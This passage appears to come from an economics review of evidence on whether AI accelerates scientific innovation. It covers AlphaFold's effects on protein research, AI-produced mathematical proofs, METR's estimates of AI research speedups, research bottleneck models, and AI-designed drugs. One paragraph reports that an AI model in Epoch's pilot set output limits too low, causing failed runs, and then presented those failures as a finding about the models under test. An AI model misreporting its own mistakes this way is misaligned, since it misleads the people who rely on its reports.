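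Among proteins with no similar solved structure, the share of crystallographers' structures that relied on molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By early 2024, more than half of the molecular replacement structures without a close experimental match started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with a close match. AlphaFold made an old technique easier to use mainly for unfamiliar proteins, so it also changes which proteins are worth studying.

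Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found this change in which proteins researchers chose to study. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had previously solved the structure of a protein with a closely matching sequence. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins for which it had high-confidence predictions. This is stronger evidence of AlphaFold's influence than the timing alone, since the decline had to level off eventually.

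Sun and colleagues also offer a way to reconcile this with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found. Let *z* be how far a project is from existing knowledge, and let

*r*(*z*) = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without it.

If AI raises the chance of success from 80% to 88% on a familiar protein and from 10% to 30% on an unfamiliar one, the ratio of the new chance to the old, *r*, is 1.1 and 3 respectively, so researchers have more reason to explore. If the tool helps most where data are plentiful, *r* is lower for less familiar proteins, and researchers have more reason to keep working on familiar ones. AlphaFold seems to encourage exploration, because it works well even on proteins unlike those whose structures laboratories have solved. The model is plausible, but nobody has yet used it to classify a large number of AI tools and checked whether each one moved its field in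 the predicted direction.

AlphaFold looks better in comparisons of individual researchers. In *AI in Science*, an Innovation Growth Lab study, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists, matching them on publication history, discipline and location. The AlphaFold users deposited 45% to 49% more structures, and more unusual ones, but Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that these users may still have been more innovative or better resourced.

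This result could be true even though the field's total hardly changed. Sun and colleagues linked about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers citing AlphaFold. If those teams deposited 47% more than they otherwise would have, the field's total would be only about 7% higher, which is easy to miss in noisy data. The teams' total number of papers rose much less, by 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories.

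There is also some evidence that predictions replace experiments in some cases. According to Hill and Stein, Qian (2026) finds that within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists move away from proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts very well, especially if few other researchers need those structures. Hill and Stein found almost no such movement in the field as a whole. Both findings can be true if researchers drop well-predicted proteins that few people need and use good predictions to start work on others.

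Drug research did not clearly follow basic research towards previously unsolved proteins. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether candidate molecules act on each protein, an early step in finding a drug, and found no significant shift. This is weak evidence that there was no shift, because the estimates are imprecise and drug companies never publish many of their tests. The result may also reflect bottlenecks later in the process.

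### What is general about AlphaFold

AlphaFold is probably the best example of AI as a method of invention. It changed how crystallographers work and which proteins biologists study. But it predicts the structures of biological molecules, so it is of little use to an economist or a geologist. By the 2019 chapter's definitions, it is a narrow method of invention, like the fMRI algorithms.

The technique for building such tools may be general. A team takes a slow, expensive measurement, collects many past results, and trains a neural network to predict new ones. In principle this could work for the strength of an alloy or the path of a storm as well as for the shape of a protein. Hybrid corn was similar in that breeders used the same method to develop different hybrids for different places.

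Few fields are as well prepared for AI as structural biology was. Its researchers had been depositing structures in one public archive since the 1970s, and journals had required them to do so since the 1990s. Since 1994 the field had run a regular competition in which teams predicted structures that laboratories had solved but not yet released, so everyone could see which methods worked. The best teams rarely averaged more than 40 out of 100 until 2016, but AlphaFold reached nearly 90 in 2020. A field with scattered data and no agreed test could use the same neural networks and get much less from them.

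Language models may depend less on such preparation, because researchers in any field can ask the same model to write code or suggest a hypothesis. The large comparisons of papers provide little evidence about this, because Ding and colleagues could not observe researchers using AI to write or to come up with ideas, and Hao and colleagues describe their analysis of generative AI as preliminary. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that AI can change how one field does research, but weak evidence about how often this happens elsewhere.

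## Whether AI speeds up innovation

To speed up innovation, AI has to help a field produce more useful results each year, not just different ones. AlphaFold changed which proteins biologists study, but laboratories kept solving structures at about the same rate. By late 2026, there was clear evidence of such an increase in mathematics, but much less in fields that depend on physical experiments.

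### Mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found the proof with the company's Claude models.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Those 34 years produced at most 31 solutions, so the annual rate rose at least 70-fold.

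The rate can't stay that high on this list. At 64 problems a year, the remaining 68 would be solved in about a year, and they are probably harder. AI companies also get more attention for solving famous problems, so progress on obscure ones may be slower.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open math problems and in October published papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. Another 27% were solved only for special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. About 42% of the papers came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

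Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost per result about 11-fold, to between $1,100 and $11,000. That is still much less than it costs to employ a mathematician for a year.

These systems do more than those Cockburn and colleagues described in their 2019 chapter. The earlier networks predicted which candidates were worth testing, and people then tested them. The systems of 2026 work out an argument and write the proof. Their results are strong evidence that AI can speed up discovery, but they don't confirm the chapter's reason for expecting it, which was better prediction from data.

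It is less clear how soon this will affect anything outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but expected some uses to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. Understanding could then become the bottleneck, since people can't read and absorb proofs 70 times as fast as before. Aaronson noted that mathematicians could also leave that work to AI.

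### Software and AI research

Famous results can give a misleading picture of a field's overall pace. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an analysis from the AI evaluation group METR, instead looked for changes in the total number of discoveries, with or without AI's help. It found only weak evidence of faster progress in mathematics, but it appeared in August, before most of the big results in that field.

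The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws in software. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. Disclosed flaws in cURL, a tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Many of these were minor, but the number rated above low severity also rose, from 2 to 14.

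METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of Gurobi, which solves planning and scheduling problems. This is surprising because a computer can easily check whether a change is an improvement, and the work is all digital, so slow laboratories and factories can't explain the result. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to search for security flaws than on using it to improve algorithms, or that companies are keeping their best algorithms secret.

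Secrecy is a particular problem in measuring AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

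Public estimates of the speedup vary widely. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the previous pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

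Some of the acceleration may have nothing to do with AI doing research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that figure a guess. On the simplest reading, AI's help alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the earlier one.

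Tests of models on complete research tasks are less encouraging. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

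*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, not as a mistake in the setup.

A model can be excellent at proofs and still misjudge whether an experiment was worth running or what its result means. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try many approaches and keep the one that works, but no program can reliably check these judgments about experiments. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress on choosing and interpreting experiments.

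Most new ideas combine old ones, so AI systems can invent by reusing existing ideas. They also do more than reuse ideas. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. In a reaction included in Aaronson's post, Moshkovitz said that OpenAI's proof of the conjecture introduces a completely new construction.

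### Why other fields may lag

Suppose a project takes ten months and its steps have to happen one after another. AI can do steps that used to take six of those months, and it does them ten times as fast. They now take 0.6 months and the rest still take four, so the project takes 4.6 months and is about 2.2 times as fast. In this simplified case,

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*g*),

where *s* is the share of the original time that went on steps AI can do, and *g* is how many times faster AI does them. Here *s* = 0.6 and *g* = 10. Even if AI did its steps instantly, the project would take four months, a speed-up of only 2.5.

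Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same reasoning to AI research to estimate how much coding tools have helped at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double their output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

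Real research is more flexible than this. If simulations become cheap, a laboratory can run more of them and do fewer experiments. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for such changes in a model with three main ingredients: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If machines become *g* times as productive at the tasks they already do, then

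speed-up = [1 − *s* × (1 − *g*^(−*b*))]^(−1/*b*).

In this equation, *s* is the share of the research budget spent on machines, and *b* runs from near 0 for weak bottlenecks to 1 for the strongest. When *b* = 1, the equation reduces to the simplified formula above, with shares of money in place of shares of time.

Jones takes *b* to be about 1/2 in a typical field, based on an earlier study of how scientific and technological output depends on the people in a team. This number is uncertain because machines may not combine with people the way people combine with each other. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which suggests that *s* is about 1/3. Making machines ten times as productive would then speed up research by a factor of 1.7, and making them infinitely productive would speed it up by a factor of 2.25. AI can do only some of the work that machines do, since some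 of it needs physical equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI can do half, the maximum speedup falls to a factor of 1.44.

An obvious reply is that *s* is not fixed. AI keeps learning to do tasks that only people could do before, and in the simplified case these new abilities matter far more than doing the same tasks faster.

| Share of the work AI can do | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
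|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Jones agrees. In a version of the model where AI is infinitely productive and takes over a quarter of the tasks people now do, research speeds up by at most a factor of 4. If AI takes over 90% of those tasks, the limit is a factor of 225.

There are some signs that the share is rising. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from their test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The best models met 65% of the test's requirements on average in October, and Fable 5.2 met 82% in November. This doesn't mean that AI can do 82% of the work, because someone still has to find and fix what is wrong.

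How far the share can rise depends on the field. Jones expects very large gains from highly capable AI in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest gains in drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experiment. A better model can design a drug trial in an afternoon, but researchers still have to wait months or years to see how patients respond.

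### Finding faster or finding better

Bottlenecks matter less if AI improves what goes into the slow steps. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a chapter that is also called *AI in Science*, use the four stages that Oettl describes for drug discovery: question, idea, design and test. They write the productivity of science as

ω = α × β × γ × δ,

with one term for each stage. They warn that a bottleneck at any stage can hold down the whole. But because the terms multiply, making the design stage ten times as productive makes science ten times as productive, even if testing doesn't improve at all. The simplified formula would put a ceiling on that gain.

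Whether trials cap AI's effect on drug development depends on what AI does at the design stage. If AI only finds candidate drugs sooner, trials still take as long as before, which limits the gain. If it finds better candidates, the same trials can produce more drugs. For example, if trials take just as long but two candidates in ten succeed instead of one, the same number of trials yields twice as many new drugs.

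Agrawal and colleagues also assumed in March 2026 that science would still need human judgement over roughly the next ten years, particularly where data are sparse. The mathematical results since then make this assumption look less safe for problems where a computer can check the answer, but Epoch's tests suggest that it still held for the design of experiments in November.

### Drugs, materials and manufacturing

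Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

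This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial mainly tested safety. Showing that a drug works requires larger and longer trials.

The timing fits the bottleneck argument. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for safety studies, and announced the molecule in early 2021. The trial results appeared in June 2025, more than four years later. AI may well have made the early work much faster, but most of the time since then has been spent on testing.

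Researchers can't tell from a single drug whether AI finds better candidates. They would need to compare the success rates of many AI-designed drugs and many conventional ones, and the later trials take years. There is no clear evidence of a change at the start of the process either. Hill and Stein found no significant shift in early drug tests towards the proteins that AlphaFold had newly made accessible.

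For a few months, economists seemed to have much better evidence from materials science. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after they got an AI tool. The paper also claimed increases in patents and new products, as we would expect if AI speeds up innovation.

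In May 2025, MIT stated that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked that the paper be removed from public discussion. The result should not be used as evidence that AI speeds up innovation or that it doesn't. Some earlier articles about AI and research still rely on it, so their conclusions may be weaker than they look.

Evidence from ordinary companies is more reliable but less direct. A June 2026 study of Spanish manufacturers by Arenas Díaz, Piva and Vivarelli links AI adoption to spending on research, not to inventions. A company that spends more on research without inventing more has become less productive at research. Companies that already planned to expand their research may also be more likely to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the higher spending.

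### The economy as a whole

Even large gains in several fields could have a small effect on the economy. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. If software becomes ten times better while construction and elder care stay the same, people will spend a growing share of their money on those two.

Economists disagree about how much this limits growth, partly because they are estimating different things. Agrawal and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.55% over ten years. But Acemoglu left out any transformation of science, which he considered unlikely within that time, so his estimate isn't evidence against such a transformation.

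Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti include automated research in their model and still find a slow start. After 20 years, output is only 4% higher than it would otherwise have been, and after 40 years it is 19% higher, because people still do some of the tasks and improve at them slowly.

A modest acceleration would still matter a great deal over time. Benjamin Jones points out that productivity growth of 1.8% a year was enough to transform living standards since the Industrial Revolution. Over 150 years, growth at that rate multiplies output about 15-fold, compared with about 47-fold at 2.6% a year.

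Gains from faster research would show up late in productivity statistics, because a new drug or material must first be tested and put into production. Companies can also use AI to write reports or answer customers, which may raise productivity without any new inventions. By November 2026 neither effect was easy to see. That month, the economist Jason Furman examined the American data in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".
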